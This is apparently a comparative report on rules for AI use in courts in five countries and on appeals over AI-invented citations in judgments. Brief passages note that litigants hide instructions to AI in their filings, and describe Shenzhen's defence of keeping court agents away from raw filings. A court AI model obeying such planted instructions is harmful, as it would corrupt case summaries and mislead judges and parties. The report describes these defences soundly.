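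Singla thinks that rules for lawyers and the public should come from Parliament, because the draft would also let courts penalise people who submit false AI-generated material. The advocates' association objects to another part of the draft, which would make lawyers declare any use of AI in their filings. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports the association's argument that advocates already answer for every document they file and that a declaration could influence the judge. The association wants them to certify instead that they have personally verified every citation. It also wants a seat on the Apex Body and audits of SUVAS, SUPACE and the court's other tools before the new system starts. The draft would let existing tools stay in use while the Secretariat took up to a year to review them.

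The Supreme Court gave the public until 20 June to comment on the draft rules. After many responses, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) allowed more time, and the consultation ran until 15 July. According to LiveLaw, when the advocates' association delivered its report, Justice Narasimha promised that the judges would deliberate extensively on the recommendations and the draft in the coming weeks. No detailed reply to the objections appears to be public. On 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court still uses its own AI tools without the compulsory register, audits and notices to the parties that its committee has proposed.

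## China: directives from the Supreme People's Court

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issues AI policy for more than 3,000 courts, whereas India's Supreme Court may lack the authority to write administrative rules for the High Courts. The Chinese court has launched its own legal language model and is moving the courts onto a single computer platform, which it uses to supervise judges as well as to process cases.

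### Independence for the court, not the judge

Under Article 131 of China's constitution, the people's courts exercise judicial power independently, without interference from administrative bodies, social organisations or individuals. But the article does not mention the people's congresses or the Communist Party. Each court answers to the congress at its own level, up to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and the Party leads all state institutions, including the courts.

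This independence belongs to the court as a whole. Court presidents and division heads may check a judge's work on cases they did not hear. In 2025 they read and checked 14.163 million cases, equal to about two-fifths of the 36.2 million that courts closed, according to the *Work Report* (2026) that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, delivered to the National People's Congress on 9 March.

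Decisional independence also protects judges from instructions by other judges, so a superior who presses a judge to change a result infringes it. Chinese court leaders see the checks as a way to keep judgments consistent and judges honest. Corruption is a real problem, and in 2025 the authorities took action against 1,004 court staff for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement.

Zhang is also the Supreme People's Court's Party secretary. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that the text Zhang read to the congress included comments from Xi Jinping and other Party leaders on an earlier draft. In its 2025 opinions on judicial work, the Party's central leadership also called for every court to handle its cases on one network. Officially, Party leadership does not entitle any official to dictate a judgment, and Chinese rules require judges to record attempts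 to interfere in their cases.

### The Opinions of December 2022

The main policy on judges' own use of AI is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* of 8 December 2022. In China, such "opinions" are policy documents for the lower courts, not judgments. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes them as guidance that nobody can enforce directly. A judge who misused AI could still face discipline under the Judges Law, which covers deliberate violations and gross negligence with serious consequences. Each court also has a committee that evaluates its judges.

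The Opinions set two deadlines. By 2025 the courts were to have a largely complete system of AI applications that significantly reduced judges' clerical work. By 2030 AI is to provide high-level support for every stage of a case, under principles that society generally accepts. State media presented the first deadline as an order in the headline *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (Cao, 2022). Neither target includes a measure of accuracy. Zhang's March 2026 report did not mention whether the courts had met the 2025 target, and the Oxford survey found in September 2025 that some courts were better equipped than others.

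Article 5 bars AI from replacing the judge's decision, however far the technology advances. AI results are only for reference, and whoever decides a case bears the responsibility.

The same article includes a right to refuse AI. The court's English version gives this right to "all users", who may choose whether to use AI assistance and may stop at any time. The Chinese text likewise refers to users of all kinds and does not mention the parties to a case. A user is most naturally whoever operates the tool, such as a judge with drafting software or a litigant with a court's chatbot. The tenant could close the chatbot, but the article gives her no clear right to stop the judge from using a summary of her file, and the Opinions do not require the court to tell her about the summary. Ferrari and colleagues also found it unclear whether litigants can opt out.

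The right is more useful to the judge, who may decline to use a tool. But Article 5 allows courts to use AI results as a reference for supervising and managing judicial work, and Article 10 encourages them to develop warnings for judgments that deviate from the norm. A judge can therefore ignore the software's recommendation, but her superiors can still use it to examine her decision.

### Local tools and a national model

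Local courts built many of the early systems. The High People's Court of Hainan province uses software that extracts the key facts from a case file and helps draft the judgment based on earlier rulings. According to the Oxford survey, judges there produce judgments in less than half the time, and drafting the written text takes 70 per cent less time. Those figures come from a 2019 article in the state newspaper China Daily and do not show whether the judgments were better or worse.

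Shanghai's High People's Court began developing its "206 System" for criminal cases in 2017 with the technology company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build in. The software checks whether the case file contains each required piece of evidence and recommends a sentence. The evidence check could protect a defendant, for example by alerting the judge that the prosecution has omitted a required forensic report. But studies that Ferrari and colleagues cite found that the system's benefits were uneven and that judges used it mostly in simple, common cases.

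Zheng (2025), a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argues in *Studies in Law and Business* that companies that supply AI to courts now also take part in judging, and that their role should be limited. Courts could instead develop their own models. In September 2024, a district court in Zhuhai launched a platform with a model that Zheng describes as the first developed by a court at the lowest level.

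The Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin in November 2024. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) calls it the court's first proprietary large language model. Faxin's database holds 320 million items, including judgments, laws and legal articles, totaling 3.67 trillion Chinese characters. The model can search this material, extract the main points from case files and draft text. The Oxford survey could not establish whether every court would receive it, but Shenzhen's intermediate court based the AI-assisted trial system it launched in 2024 on the model.

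A common model could help a judge in a remote county court, who may have few experienced colleagues to ask. It also concentrates several roles in the Supreme People's Court, which supplies the model, writes the policy on using it, supervises the judges who use it and hears some of the final appeals.

### From a warning to a supervisor

The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and compares it with the judge's actual sentence. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

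Suppose a man steals goods from a shop, and the software predicts 20 months in prison. The judge imposes 12 months because the man has repaid the owner and cares for a disabled child. Her sentence is 40 per cent below the prediction, so if the threshold were 30 per cent, the platform would flag it, even though she had good reasons that earlier cases may not reflect.

The effect depends on who receives the warning. If only the judge sees it, she can check whether she overlooked something and keep her sentence. If her head of division also sees it, he can ask her to explain, and she knows that colleagues at her court will evaluate her performance. She may change the sentence to 15 months, just inside the threshold, to avoid trouble, even though nobody has ordered her to.

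The same warning could expose a judge who took a bribe to give a light sentence. Superiors cannot read every file closely, but they can start with the software's list of unusual results. Without it, a head of division might never notice either judge.

The Supreme People's Court introduced its system for finding similar cases in 2015, and Ferrari and colleagues write that one purpose was to strengthen control over ordinary judges and narrow their discretion. They also write that Faxin alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that a record of every action feeds into the judge's performance review. Their source for this is a manuscript by Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*. The Oxford survey, which relies largely on state media for its account of the national model, describes only research and drafting functions. Courts may use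 Faxin in different ways, so the claim about alerts and reviews is weak evidence of what happens in all of them.

Official evidence for the wider trend is stronger. An explanation attached to the 2026 work report describes the new national platform, which the courts were still piloting. It links case management with staff management and gives managers real-time access to trial data from the whole country. The Supreme People's Court wants supervision to shift from checking cases afterwards to issuing warnings while they are under way and preventing problems before they arise. A warning during a case can affect the judgment before it is issued, and so before anyone can appeal.

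Prosecutors have tried similar technology. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecutors' offices tested a system that searched criminal judgments for possible grounds to challenge them. Chinese prosecutors supervise the courts as well as bringing charges, so one side in a criminal trial had software to find possible errors in the judge's decision. In 2025 courts decided 8,728 cases that prosecutors had formally challenged and changed the result in 3,992. The report does not give the number of challenges that began with AI.

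### The limits stated in 2026

Zhang's March report stated, in its one sentence on AI in judging, that the courts would develop AI systems steadily and cautiously, that the systems would only assist, and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. *Two Sessions* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, called this a "red line". Zhang's sentence repeated the principle of 2022 and added no penalty or means of inspection. Six months earlier, Liu Guixiang, a judge of the same court, had warned more specifically about bias, lack of transparency and leaks of private information, as Yoo (2025) reports in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*.

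The most detailed limits come from a guide to AI agents in the courts, published in May 2026 by Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions. Agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, such as reading a file, searching for law and filling in forms. Shenzhen's courts have used large language models since 2023 and now run several agents together. The guide warns that a judge who simply orders an agent to "generate a judgment" may hand over the fact-finding and legal reasoning without noticing.

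It therefore prohibits four things:

- giving agents the power to judge, approve or decide;
- feeding them data that nobody has checked and cleaned;
- letting them use tools that the court has not certified;
- bypassing security controls.

A judge must decide which evidence to accept, what happened, how the law applies and what the result is. The software must block requests for a suggested ruling or a one-click conclusion and stop for human confirmation at each key decision. The court must log everything the agents do.

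These rules are stricter than the 2022 Opinions, which support AI assistance with judgments in all types of case. A system that recommends sentences, as Shanghai's does, would be hard to reconcile with the guide. But the guide is advisory, and the court that helped to write it also develops the tools. The guide does not require the court to tell the parties that agents worked on their case.

One security measure could make omissions more likely. Because litigants can hide instructions to the AI in their documents, the guide bars agents, in principle, from reading raw filings. Agents should instead receive information that the court has already extracted and structured. In the tenant's case, the extraction might drop the landlord's letter before the agent started its summary. A judge who compared the summary with the extracted data would not notice the omission.

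### The Opinions of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a second set of Opinions, with 24 provisions, on how courts should handle disputes involving AI. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the Opinions as a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law and carries considerable practical authority.

Most of it concerns private disputes. For example, a person harmed by an AI product must generally prove that someone was at fault, unless existing law provides otherwise. The judges did not settle whether AI-generated work can have copyright or how to treat the unauthorised use of copyrighted works to train models. These rules do not govern the software that judges use.

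A smaller part of the Opinions covers AI in court proceedings. Lawyers and litigants who use AI to prepare filings or reports on similar cases must verify the laws and cases they cite, disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result. Anyone who uses AI to fabricate evidence or bring a sham lawsuit may face a fine, detention or prosecution. The Opinions also advise judges on how to assess AI-generated evidence. Zhao reports no duty for judges to disclose their own use of AI.

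The Xiamen Maritime Court had already gone further with lawyers. In 2025 it suspected that a lawyer had used AI in a submission about an arbitration agreement, and ordered disclosure of the tools, the purpose and the exact passages affected. It then issued trial guidelines that also require litigants who use AI on evidence or important facts to disclose their prompts and how they checked the output. Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the reported guidelines would have required the judge in that case to disclose any use of Faxin to summarise the submission.

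The Supreme People's Court drafted the September document without consulting the general public, according to *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026), a post on the legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. A group led by senior staff in the court's research office began work in 2025 and consulted local courts, government departments, industry and selected experts. Finder thinks the group probably also consulted the Party's propaganda department, because the department shares responsibility with the court for rules on intellectual property and AI. The court's judicial committee, a group of its senior judges, approved the text in principle but asked for changes, for instance on the personal rights of people who have died.

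The Supreme People's Court can produce policy documents faster than formal judicial interpretations, which it expects to last longer. The National People's Congress has a system for recording and reviewing the court's interpretations and other normative documents, but the 2026 work report mentions no review of the court's AI policy.

### Help or constraint

Chinese judges have good reason to want help. Ferrari and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown only threefold. In 2025 the courts took on 37.486 million cases, 10.8 per cent more than the year before. A tool that shows each judge the usual range of sentences also makes the law fairer if drivers with the same record and blood alcohol level receive very different sentences in neighbouring towns. Judges may reject the sentencing recommendations.

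The case that the tools constrain judges rests mainly on how the software works and what officials want from it. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it, so unusual cases end up in standard templates. Appeals are also less useful if the higher court trusts the same recommendation. The effect could grow over time, because judgments that follow the software become training data for the next version, which would then favor the same answer more strongly. The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives, and nobody has published a measurement of how often Chinese judges change their decisions because of a warning.

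The Supreme People's Court reports that the eight areas that had tested the national platform for more than six months, including Zhejiang, Sichuan and Tibet, had lower rates of appeal and retrial requests than the national average. The court takes this as a sign that the platform settles disputes more effectively. But the areas may have had lower rates before testing began, and the court did not publish a comparison. A low appeal rate can also mean that losing parties see no point in appealing. The platform combines filing, case management and supervision, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of AI.

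Outside researchers could use published judgments to compare sentences for the same crime before and after a province introduced warnings. A narrower spread would suggest that judges had become more uniform, but it would not show whether they had corrected mistakes or avoided trouble. Courts put 10.979 million documents online in 2025, equal to about three for every ten cases they closed. Some of the gap is legitimate, because courts protect privacy and some cases end without a judgment, but researchers cannot tell what else is missing.

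The 2022 Opinions require AI systems to be open to examination by the bodies responsible for them, but do not require them to be open to the public. If the Shenzhen court let independent researchers read its logs, the researchers could see what an agent produced and what the judge then changed. The Supreme People's Court could publish how many warnings judges received from the warning systems, how often judges changed the result afterwards, and how many of the changed judgments higher courts later overturned.

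## The five sets of court rules compared

All five systems leave the decision in a case to a human judge, but they differ on who may inspect the judge's software and whether the parties are told about it. The table compares the main national rules, using the interim guidance for federal courts for the United States and the Opinions of 2022 for China. The English column also includes the position statement of October 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were still a draft when Jagran described them on 24 November, so the Indian column shows what would apply where a Chief Justice adopted them.

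| | England and Wales | United States (federal) | Brazil | India (draft) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Senior judges | Task force set up by the Administrative Office | National Council of Justice (CNJ) | Supreme Court committee | Supreme People's Court |
| Legal force | Guidance | Interim guidance, unpublished | Binding rule | Draft; binding once a Chief Justice adopts it | Policy that nobody can enforce directly |
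| Whom it covers | Judges and their staff, as advice | Federal judges and all court staff, as advice | Every court except the Supreme Federal Court | All courts, tribunals and commissions that decide disputes | Courts at every level |
| Who approves a tool | Steering group under the lead AI judge | Each local court | The court itself; a national committee can change the risk rating | A committee of judges in each High Court; the Apex Body for the Supreme Court | Courts build or choose local tools; the Supreme People's Court supplies a national model |
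| Register | None in the guidance | None; an internal information site was under consideration | Sinapses, plus a public list | One per court, public with exceptions | No public register |
| Audit, and by whom | None in the guidance | None in the published summary | Regular for high-risk tools; the committee can order audits, including external ones | Every tool yearly, in-house only | Examination by the bodies responsible for the system |
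| Duty to tell the parties | None | None; users consider whether to disclose | General notices about AI services; mention in a decision is optional | Yes, if AI materially assists | None |
| Members from outside the judiciary | None; judges write the guidance | None; judges and court staff | Bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, without a vote | About half of the Apex Body | None; the Communist Party leads the courts |
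| Penalty | None of its own | None of its own | Correction or suspension of a tool; the CNJ can discipline judges | Suspension of a tool; none for the judge | None of its own; the Judges Law covers serious misconduct |

Local rules can be stricter than national ones. New York's policy binds the state's judges, and Kerala and Gujarat can already discipline people who break theirs.

### One summarising tool in five countries

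Suppose the court in the tenant's case wants software that condenses case files for its judges.

In England and Wales, the steering group would have to assess the tool before judges used it. The guidance requires no public record of it and gives nobody outside the courts a right to inspect it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarising as a useful task for AI but tells judges to read the underlying documents. The tenant would learn about the summary only if her judge chose to mention it.

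An American federal court could approve the tool itself, and the national guidance would only encourage the court to consider defining the tool's tasks. Any further limits would depend on the judge. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes one judge, Goddard, who uses AI for first drafts of orders and has written guidelines for her own chambers to protect private information. Outsiders have no national record of approved tools to consult, and the judge decides whether to tell the parties.

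A Brazilian court would assess the tool's risk itself, almost certainly rating it low, and register the tool in Sinapses before using it. The CNJ resolution requires the entry to give only the tool's purpose and objectives, whether the court worked with others on it, and whether the court bought or built it. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders may ask to see audit and monitoring reports. The tenant could see the tool's name on the main screen of the electronic case system, but not whether her judge had used it on her file.

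Under the Indian draft, the tool would need approval from the High Court's AI Committee after an impact assessment. The court's register would record the supplier, the conditions of approval, the audits and any incidents. Court staff would inspect the tool every year, and the court would have to tell the tenant that software had helped analyse her documents.

A Chinese court could build its own tool or use Faxin, the national model, which can already extract the main points of a file. The Opinions allow the bodies responsible for the system, but not the public, to examine it. They do not require the court to tell the tenant that it used the system.

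Only the Indian rules would give her notice, and they are not in force. Even that notice may not help much, because none of the five sets of rules entitles the parties to see the summary itself. Her lawyer, who put the landlord's letter in the file, would notice within minutes that it was missing from the three-page summary, whereas an auditor might never find out that the letter existed.

There are serious objections to handing over the summary. Judges' working papers are confidential so that judges can think freely, and a losing party could treat every omission as a ground of appeal. But a summary made before the judge has formed a view is closer to a court document than to private notes. A court could send it to both sides before the hearing, give them a few days to point out omissions, and keep everything the judge writes afterwards confidential.

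### Inspecting tools, inspecting judges

ThePrint's *AI in courts* (2026) places India's draft between the European Union's detailed legislation and America's looser guidance, and describes it as far more cautious than China's approach. That is fair as to how much the draft regulates, but the article goes too far in suggesting that the draft gives AI no substantive role in adjudication. One of the draft's committees would develop tools "to assist in adjudication", and judges could ask an approved tool for advice on a sentence.

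India's draft requires more frequent audits than Brazil's resolution but allows less outside scrutiny. Brazilian courts must publish an account of each tool, including its cost, its intended and actual results and its risk of error, and the court or the national committee can submit that account to an external audit. To protect suppliers' code, the resolution doesn't require unrestricted access to it, but an auditor can still test what the tool produces. India's draft forbids courts to share the code for an audit outside their premises and requires in-house auditors.

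The draft also creates a research centre where outside academics, lawyers and think-tank fellows would evaluate tools for the courts. The Apex Body would oversee the centre and decide how many experts it had, so an academic who found a serious fault in a tool would report it to the body that may have approved it.

The committees that approve tools in India's High Courts would have no guaranteed outside member, only judges and officers of the AI Secretariat. Brazil's outside members sit on the committee that can change a tool's rating, but they cannot vote on the change. At India's Supreme Court, outsiders on the Apex Body would help approve tools. In Brazil, and in India's High Courts and the courts under them, judges and court staff make that decision. This protects institutional independence, but it also means the people who want the time savings decide whether the tool is safe enough.

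Courts can also use AI to monitor judges. China's warnings about unusual sentences are the clearest case, but Brazil's resolution also allows tools that detect departures from a court's usual pattern of decisions. It rates them as low risk, provided the court uses them internally and they do not replace human assessment. Such a tool could help a court notice that two of its chambers treat identical claims differently, but a court president could also use it to find out which judges disagree with him. The low rating exempts it from an impact assessment. India's draft bans continuous monitoring of judges unless a law authorises it, but permits analytical tools for assessing a court's performance. Where only one judge in a court handles a given subject, measuring the court's performance in that subject would effectively measure hers too.

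Disciplining judges carries a similar risk, because a superior can misuse it against one judge, whereas suspending a shared tool affects every judge equally. Brazil's rules provide for both penalties. The Indian draft provides only for action against the tool, which is safer for judges' independence in deciding cases.

### UNESCO's guidelines as a yardstick

UNESCO's final *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* date from 3 December 2025, according to a notice from IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils (*Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*, 2025). CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as practical guidance for judicial institutions and individual judges. They set out fifteen principles, two more than the consultation draft summarised in Whittaker's *UNESCO guidelines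 for use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*.

UNESCO's guidelines bind no court, and the main texts in England, the United States, Brazil and China are older, so a gap in those texts does not mean that the countries rejected UNESCO's advice. India's text came out six months after the guidelines, so its drafters could have drawn on them.

The law firm OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* lists four of the principles: human oversight, security, auditability and transparency. All five countries' rules require or recommend human oversight, though India's draft would let an officer skip checking an AI output by recording reasons. All five also address security in some form. Brazil requires courts to isolate their data from that of a cloud provider's other customers, and India's draft adds a yearly cybersecurity audit. China's most specific controls are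 in Shenzhen's advisory guide.

The rules in England and Wales and in the United States do not cover auditability. A judge in either jurisdiction can check a particular output, but nobody has a duty to examine how the tool performs across hundreds of cases, which is the only way to discover that it tends to omit handwritten letters. China's rules have the responsible bodies examine the tools, but the results are not published.

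On transparency, the English guidance is "published online to promote transparency, open justice and public confidence", but this makes only the advice public, not the tools or their use in a case. The American federal courts disclose less, because the public has only the summary that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) gave to senators. China's Opinions do not require anyone to tell the parties about AI use. Brazil publishes information about tools but lets judges choose not to disclose their use of AI in a case. Its resolution promises that people will know about AI use "where applicable", provided this does not damage the efficiency or credibility of judgments. If people would trust a judgment less once they knew how the judge prepared it, withholding that information would not fix the problem.

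India's draft includes all four demands, and Brazil's resolution includes all but disclosure in the individual case. But a principle is fairly easy to satisfy on paper. The CNJ defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated whenever technically possible, so a tool can count as auditable for years without an audit.

### Detailed rules and actual enforcement

Brazil's rules are among the most detailed of the five, but there is little public evidence that they are enforced. The resolution requires the national committee to publish a yearly report with the results of audits. No audit report or suspended tool appears to be public, and in November 2025 the committee was still asking courts which AI projects they had. India's draft, the other long text, has no enforcement record to examine.

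The United States has some of the thinnest rules of the five, and its guidance carries no penalty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* published replies in which Judges Wingate and Neals admitted that their staff had used generative AI to draft orders containing serious errors. The judges explained themselves under pressure from a senator, after the errors had appeared in orders that anyone could read.

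China's Supreme People's Court cannot directly enforce its AI Opinions, but its new national platform gives managers real-time access to trial data. This access gives the court considerable power over judges, which it could use without any detailed rules on software quality. In England and Wales, the steering group can stop a tool before any judge uses it, which may be more effective than punishing someone later. The guidance does not require the group to publish its refusals, so the public cannot tell whether it has ever refused a tool.

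The experience of these five countries suggests that enforcement depends more on whether somebody can see a failure and has a reason to act than on how long the rules are. The CNJ moved quickly against lawyers who hid instructions in their filings, because judges were the victims. In the tenant's case, nobody who could act knows that the summary left out the letter. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, though, and Brazil's committee has had its internal rules only since April 2026.

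Strict enforcement of Brazil's rules would not change that much either. A low-risk summariser must undergo periodic review, but the reviewers would find the missing letters only if they compared a sample of summaries with the original files, which the resolution does not require.

The detailed rules have had one clear benefit, which is that they make non-compliance easier to detect. Because Brazilian courts must register their tools, the committee could record in published minutes that few courts were using the platform. The English guidance did not create a register, so a similar gap could not be measured there.

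## Appeals and discipline when AI errors reach a court order

A litigant can challenge a bad judgment without any AI-specific rule. She can ask the judge to correct it and, if that fails, appeal to a higher court, whose judges compare the written reasons with the law and the case file. Sometimes no appeal is needed. Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their own faulty orders, and a Brazilian trial court corrected the judgment that cited imaginary witnesses after one of the parties objected. On appeal, judges must decide how an AI error affects the judgment, and courts in India, Colombia and the United States have given different answers.

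### Four precedents that did not exist

The Indian case began as a property dispute in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, and the trial judge appointed a lawyer as commissioner to record the physical features of the property. The defendants objected to the commissioner's report. On 19 August 2025 the judge rejected their objections and cited four precedents that did not exist.

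The defendants discovered this and went to the High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, the judge admitted that an AI tool had produced the citations, said the mistake was made in good faith and promised to be more careful. In January 2026 Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari upheld the order anyway, because the trial judge had stated and applied the law correctly. A commissioner's report is only one piece of evidence, and the defendants could still challenge it at trial.

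The defendants then went to the Supreme Court of India. In an interim order of 27 February 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe temporarily barred the trial court from relying on the report. They declared that a decision based on invented judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making". They called on the government's two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate to assist the court. No final ruling appears to be public. Justice Narasimha chairs the committee that published India's draft AI regulations three months after the order.

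### A judge who showed his questions

*Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, a ruling by Colombia's constitutional court (the Corte Constitucional), concerns a five-year-old boy with autism whose health insurer charged fees for his therapy. His mother, whom the court calls Blanca to protect the family's privacy, lives in extreme poverty. She brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, and won in December 2022. The insurer appealed.

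On 30 January 2023 the appeal judge upheld her victory. He stated his conclusion, listed the relevant constitutional articles, discussed a similar 2016 ruling and found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He then said he would use ChatGPT to extend his arguments, and pasted in four questions with the answers. One question was whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases.

The case reached the Corte Constitucional without either side taking it there, because Colombian courts send it their *tutela* rulings and it chooses some for review. In April 2023 its selection panel declined to review this one. Two of the court's judges and the public ombudsman then asked the court to reconsider, because no Colombian law or ruling covered the use of AI in judgments.

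The investigation that followed went well beyond a normal appeal. The judges took sworn testimony from the man who had written the judgment, questioned universities and OpenAI, and had their staff test his questions on ChatGPT. In August 2024 they ruled that his judgment was valid because he had analysed and decided the case before consulting the chatbot.

They also criticised him for copying a wrong answer from ChatGPT into the judgment with an assurance that he had checked it. ChatGPT had told him that the fee exemption came from Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that has nothing to do with the exemption. They said his questions also invited the chatbot to solve the case, when at most he should have asked it for descriptive information, such as what autism is.

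The court changed part of the result for a reason unrelated to AI, requiring the insurer to pay for all the boy's medical journeys, not only those to therapy. It also gave the country's judicial council four months to publish guidance on generative AI, which neither side had asked for, and ordered it to send the ruling to every court. The council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024) circulated the ruling to all judicial staff that October with a short explainer.

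### An order from the winning side

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed an order from a divorce case. A trial court had granted the divorce in July 2022 after the husband notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a notice. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not looked for her properly. The judge refused in an order that relied on two invented cases.

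American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side's lawyer has drafted, and the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted this one. She had already cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The judge may never have used an AI tool, so a rule on judges' use of AI might not have prevented the mistake.

In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), the Court of Appeals of Georgia gave Shahid the permission she needed to appeal. She pointed out the invented cases in her brief. Lynch did not address the point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her reply were either invented or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees.

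Lynch argued that the appeal judges could not review the trial judge's findings because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The appeal judges held that the two invented cases rebutted that presumption and made meaningful review of the order impossible. On 30 June 2025 they vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. They also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most the law allowed. They made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order.

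### What makes a decision invalid

None of these courts treated the use of AI as a reason in itself to set a decision aside, but they disagreed about which consequences of its use would justify doing so.

The High Court in Andhra Pradesh asked whether the judge got the law right. In Georgia, the appeal judges asked whether the order gave them anything to review. The Corte Constitucional asked who did the reasoning, and held that a judge who lets AI interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or reach the decision violates the right to a hearing before the lawful judge, even if the result is correct.

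India's Supreme Court has since adopted a much stricter test for invented material. The case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), arose from insolvency proceedings that a Mumbai tribunal had opened against a company in August 2024. The tribunal cited six precedents. When the company's suspended director appealed, the appeal tribunal repeated all six in its own judgment and dismissed the appeal. The director's lawyer did not point out that they were false until the case reached the Supreme Court. The justices checked and found that three did not exist, one had the wrong citation and an invented paragraph, and two were real cases with invented paragraphs.

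On 2 July 2026 the same two justices set both rulings aside. They declared that a decision resting on even "an iota" of invented precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome. They added that their ruling did not affect the rightful use of AI.

This test is easy to apply. Appeal judges do not have to guess whether a false citation influenced a colleague, and a judge cannot rely on them to rescue a careless order. But it burdens the parties. The bank had to start again nearly two years after the tribunal first ruled in its favour, although the justices expressed no view on whether the tribunal had been wrong about the debt. If Colombia had been as strict about every AI falsehood, Blanca would have had to wait for another judge to hear the insurer's appeal because of a wrong statute in a passage the judgment did not need. Georgia's approach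 is a reasonable compromise, since it sends a case back when the reasoning depends on the invented authorities. If an appeal court found that the other reasons were sound and sufficient, it could correct the false citation and leave the result alone.

The Colombian test is the most ambitious and the hardest to apply. The court concluded that the judge had decided before consulting ChatGPT because his judgment was in that order and he said so under oath. But a judge who asked ChatGPT for the answer first and wrote a conventional analysis afterwards would produce the same document.

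### When an error becomes misconduct

Most legal systems keep appeals, which correct judgments, separate from discipline, which deals with judges, because a judge who could lose her job for a wrong ruling would soon rule as her superiors liked. Brazil's national inspectorate of judges, the Corregedoria Nacional de Justiça (2024), applied this principle to a complaint about several appeal judges in a case unrelated to AI. The complainant really wanted it to re-examine the judges' ruling, so it told him to use the ordinary appeals.

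Brazil's courts investigate their own judges in the first instance. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) generally stays out of disciplinary proceedings under way in a court unless something is illegal or grossly irregular, but its inspectorate can step in when a single judge there has closed a complaint. The CNJ also expects complaints to be specific. Its *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000* (2024) recorded that a general challenge to the judiciary's use of ChatGPT identified no particular administrative act, and noted that a working group already existed.

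Some errors become disciplinary matters. The CNJ has held that a judge who ignored higher courts' rulings and persisted in plainly wrong calculations deserved censure, though too much time had passed to impose it. By that standard, a judge would probably not be disciplined for relying on one invented precedent, but might be for continuing to do so after a warning.

In India, where the High Courts discipline trial judges, the inquiry in the Andhra Pradesh case consisted of a request for an explanation, a report from the judge and a caution. No penalty for the judge appears to be public. The Supreme Court called the conduct misconduct, which implies that a caution may not be enough, but it has since been less clear about judges. In July it said that an advocate who cites invented judgments without checking them commits misconduct, and that a judge who relies on them commits "a serious lapse".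 It ordered the Bar Council to draw up principles and disciplinary measures for lawyers, but gave no such order for judges or tribunal members. Yet according to the bank, its lawyers had not cited the six precedents, and the tribunal had found them through its own research.

Discipline for invented citations threatens judicial independence less than discipline for wrong conclusions, because whether a case exists does not depend on the judge's view of the law. A court president could still check only the judges he dislikes, but checking every judgment would avoid this. The Supreme Court of India worried about the burden of verifying each authority by hand, but software can compare citations with a law database before a judge signs. Checking names and numbers would have caught four of the Mumbai tribunal's six false precedents. Catching the other two would have required comparing the quoted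 paragraphs with the originals.

The software's maker could also be held responsible. In a journal article on the Colombian ruling, Losano (2026) asks whether the maker or the judge who signs a faulty judgment should answer for it.

The ruling that Losano examines in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* requires the judge to verify whatever the AI tool produces and to understand its risks.

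### Errors that never reach an appeal court

The errors in all these cases were visible on the page, yet six false precedents got past an appeal tribunal. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that in March 2026 the same Supreme Court bench described invented AI judgments as a problem of epidemic proportions, and that covers only the ones people notice.

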